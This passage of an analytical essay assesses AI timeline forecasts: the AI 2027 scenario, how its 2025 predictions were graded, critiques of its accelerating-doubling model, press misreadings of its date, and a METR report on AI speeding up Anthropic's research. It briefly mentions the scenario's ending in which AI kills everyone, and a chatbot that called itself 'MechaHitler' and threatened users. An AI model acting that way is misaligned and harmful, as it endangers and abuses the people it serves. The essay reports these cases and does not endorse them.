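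The original question about $10^{35}$ FLOP remains untested. Grok 4's training compute was 8.3 orders of magnitude short of that amount, and if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, developers won't reach it until about 2040. In effective compute, they might need only five more years. A positive answer could come much sooner than a negative one. If transformative AI arrives with less effective compute, $10^{35}$ FLOP was presumably enough. To learn that it isn't enough, developers would have to reach that amount, work with it for several years and fail. Even then, they would be using newer methods, so nobody could be sure what researchers would have achieved with those of 2020.

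### *What 2026 Looks Like*

In August 2021, five months after the trillion-fold scenario, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress. He had meant to continue it until AGI arrived, but lost his nerve and stopped at 2026.

In Kokotajlo's story, large companies tune their language models into popular but erratic chatbots in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI assistants become important by 2026, which also happened. He underestimated how quickly AI would improve at the board game Diplomacy, which requires players to negotiate and form alliances. In the story, AI matches human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He was too pessimistic about politics. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, but a member of his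 later team has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

METR's trials and FRI's surveys found a similar pattern, in which forecasters did worse when they had to judge what people would do with a technology. But one story with a few checkable claims is too little to confirm the pattern. The correct guess about chatbots is impressive mainly because few people made it in 2021.

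### The 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had found no good scenario that followed events all the way through. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say in *AI 2027* that they wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending, and then threw the draft away and started again. The published story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. It has two endings, and in the worse one AI kills everyone.

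*AI 2027* includes many figures so that people can check its story against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these figures with events up to the end of 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They scored each of 15 quantitative predictions for speed, where 1 means that events moved at the story's pace and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. They concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the story's pace.

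The forecast was least accurate on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real faults in software. In the story, the best score rose from 72 per cent to 85 by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5. OpenAI's value reached \$500 billion in October instead of June. Measured from the story's publication in April, that took about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about \$20 billion, slightly more than the \$18 billion predicted.

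The prediction of how much AI would speed up research on software got a poor grade because the estimated starting point changed. When the group wrote the story, METR hadn't yet published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. Lifland and Kokotajlo later lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year, so the speed-up had grown during the year, but from a lower base.

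Lifland and Kokotajlo's figure of 65 per cent also depends on how they averaged the scores. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which mostly grew as expected. The simple average of all 15 scores is 75 per cent, and the median is 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead grouped the predictions by subject and combined the groups, which gives a lower score of between 58 and 66 per cent. This was reasonable, because they worry most about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute.

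Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. As the story predicted, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants but few people used them, while programming agents caught on quickly. But the story put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and Lifland and Kokotajlo think the real leader was at most two months ahead. The story also claimed that AI systems would no longer do anything as extreme as threatening users without being prompted. They named xAI's chatbot as a possible counterexample because it called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, though users had partly provoked it.

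Vague predictions leave more room for generous grading. Lifland and Kokotajlo said that some of the predictions were easy because they were already true in April 2025. A reader asked how anyone could grade the gap between companies without saying which company is ahead. Another reader pointed out that a chart accompanying the story gave OpenBrain's model, Agent-1, an 80 per cent time horizon of a working week to a month. No real system came close in 2025, yet much of the description of Agent-1 was graded as correct.

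If progress continued at 65 per cent of the story's pace, the story's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. For example, the end of 2027 is 33 months after publication, and 33 divided by 0.65 is about 51 months, or July 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow. By July, after more data came in, they put the pace nearer to 75 per cent. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

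### A trend that reaches infinity

The group published the story with a statistical model that forecast when AI would be able to do all of a company's programming. One version extrapolated METR's time horizons, which had been doubling at regular intervals. But the modellers gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. They reasoned that going from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

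The blogger titotal, who had also examined the claim about the falling apple, published a long critique of the model in 2025. One of his main objections was to the shrinking doubling times. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$T\left(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}\right) = 10\,T\left(1 - 0.9^{n}\right)$$

which never exceeds $10\,T$. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever it was at the start.

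| Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10 per cent faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 40 | 200 months | 49 months |

Twenty doublings multiply a model's horizon by about a million. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, as the forecast assumes, a model that starts with a horizon a million times shorter needs 40 doublings instead of 20 but reaches the same point only five months later. The forecast therefore depends very little on AI's present abilities and almost entirely on the assumed 10 per cent. titotal thought the evidence for this assumption was weak, and that impressive-looking charts had given a short story more authority than it deserved.

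Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded part of the critique, acknowledging an error in a chart they had shared. The error affects their grade. By the end of 2025, METR's 80 per cent horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the actual model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty chart. The modellers still defended the idea of accelerating growth and kept a setting for it in the new model they released in December 2025.

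The score of 1.04 does little to distinguish steady growth from accelerating growth. In the example where the first doubling takes five months, steady growth produces 2.4 doublings in a year and accelerating growth produces 2.6. After three years, they have produced about 7 and 12 doublings, a thirtyfold difference in the horizon. Forecasts that match the early data can therefore differ widely for 2027 and 2028.

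By August 2026 the group had come to share most of titotal's doubts about this way of forecasting. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for their model. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to fully automated programming, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about how strongly the trend accelerates. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. This speedup is closer to the event they want to forecast, but most of the data on it are self-reports, which proved unreliable in METR's first trial.

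### The year in the title

Many readers took *AI 2027* to predict that AGI would arrive in 2027. On the day of publication, Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander and others in the group had medians between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a 20 per cent chance that things would go at least that fast.

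The most likely year can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 15 per cent to the years before 2027, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, and spreads the remaining 50 per cent thinly over later decades. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2028, and the chance that the event comes after 2027 is 65 per cent. The chance that it comes in 2027 by exactly the route in the story is far smaller than 20 per cent, because each detail of the route must also come true (the conjunction rule).

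Kokotajlo's median forecast was later than the story's timeline, so the grade of 65 per cent for 2025 was close to what he had expected. If the story places an event in mid-2027, 27 months after publication, and his median for it was mid-2028, 39 months after publication, he expected reality to move at about 27/39, or 69 per cent, of the story's pace. A reader who took the title literally would see the same grade as a clear failure.

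News reports in 2026 mostly took the 2027 date literally. In January, after the group published new estimates, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that autonomous programming was now likely in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It did quote Kokotajlo saying that the group's dates were already later than 2027 when the scenario was published. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called the update "backpedaling", and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment".

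Press coverage also changed some details. The Irish Examiner correctly reported that AI kills everyone by mid-2030 in one ending of *AI 2027*. *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, an article by the Romanian channel Antena 3 based on one in The Guardian, gave the date as the middle of the 2030s. It also said that the American vice-president, JD Vance, had apparently referred to *AI 2027* in an interview, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had dismissed it as a work of fiction.

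AI 2027 is partly responsible for the misreading. Its title contains a year, and its front page introduced the scenario as a "best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. The front page had no note explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The site had its first million visitors long before then, and most of them probably never saw Alexander's post.

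Kokotajlo has revised his own forecasts in both directions. The first four rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the remaining rows concern more narrowly defined events.

| When he gave it | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
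| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Fully automated programming | Late 2029, then mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers | Around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers | 2027 |

### The reversal of November 2026

The last change followed a report by METR, which had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI itself. That makes progress about

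$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In that scenario, AI nearly doubles the pace of algorithmic research by the end of 2026. The 1.7-fold speedup, however, applies to all AI progress, part of which comes from more compute. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to produce that speedup. The whole group now expects AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

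This greatly surprised forecasters who had focused on the subject. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt, who devised the SlowCorp exercise, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR is right, people whose scenarios are widely considered extreme underestimated how soon the speed-up would appear.

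Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 plausible. At the low end, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24, and the scenario would again be ahead of actual progress. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration is also hard to see without data on Anthropic's unreleased models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

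Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to appear to be making fast progress, though METR takes no payment for its work.

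The report also bears on whether more research labour speeds up progress when compute doesn't grow faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, but the gap is what one would expect if staff exaggerate their gains, if a lack of chips still delays experiments, or both.

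Lifland and colleagues wrote their post quickly and warned that it might contain errors. They used several methods, most of which extend recent trends and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their old model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027, but that model had just failed badly. The methods also share their main input, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

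### Who grades, and which scenarios people remember

People who grade their own forecasts make many small choices that outsiders would often make differently. The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* calls the SWE-bench prediction "remarkably close" because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82 per cent in September 2025. It also credits an earlier model, Opus 4.1, with 80 per cent, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo, who graded their own forecast more harshly than the post did, give that model 74.5 per cent. The two scores probably differ because developers often publish one score for a single attempt and a higher one for the best of several.

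*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, another outside check, lists 53 predictions and rates 27 of them (51 per cent) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Another 13 are only "emerging", and nine cannot be tested yet. Excluding both groups leaves 31 predictions with a clear verdict, of which 27 is 87 per cent. Only 14 of the 53 predictions, or 26 per cent, are confirmed. The tracker's author and a critic could therefore accurately cite very different success rates from the same table.

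A percentage also means little without a comparison. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides one in a survey of forecasts for 2025, though the AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis. Respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81, so they were too optimistic as well. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while *AI 2027*'s estimate of OpenAI's revenue was only 10 per cent too low. The scenario did fairly well, roughly matching the survey on one question and beating it on the other.

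People went back to Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario because it had turned out well, so it is a selected case, like the famous mistakes of experts. The AI Futures Project introduces him by saying that the scenario "held up well", and people took *AI 2027* seriously partly for that reason. *AI 2027* is a better test of his skill because it was famous before anyone knew how 2025 would go, and critics would have remembered it if it had failed completely.

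Even a good grade for 2025 is little evidence about the story's most disputed claim, that automated research will make AI improve very rapidly. The predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends, and someone who expected those trends to level off in 2027 could have made the same ones. When *AI 2027* appeared, its authors planned to offer prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A slower scenario with equally precise figures for 2026 and 2027 would have let graders compare the two forecasts where they diverge.
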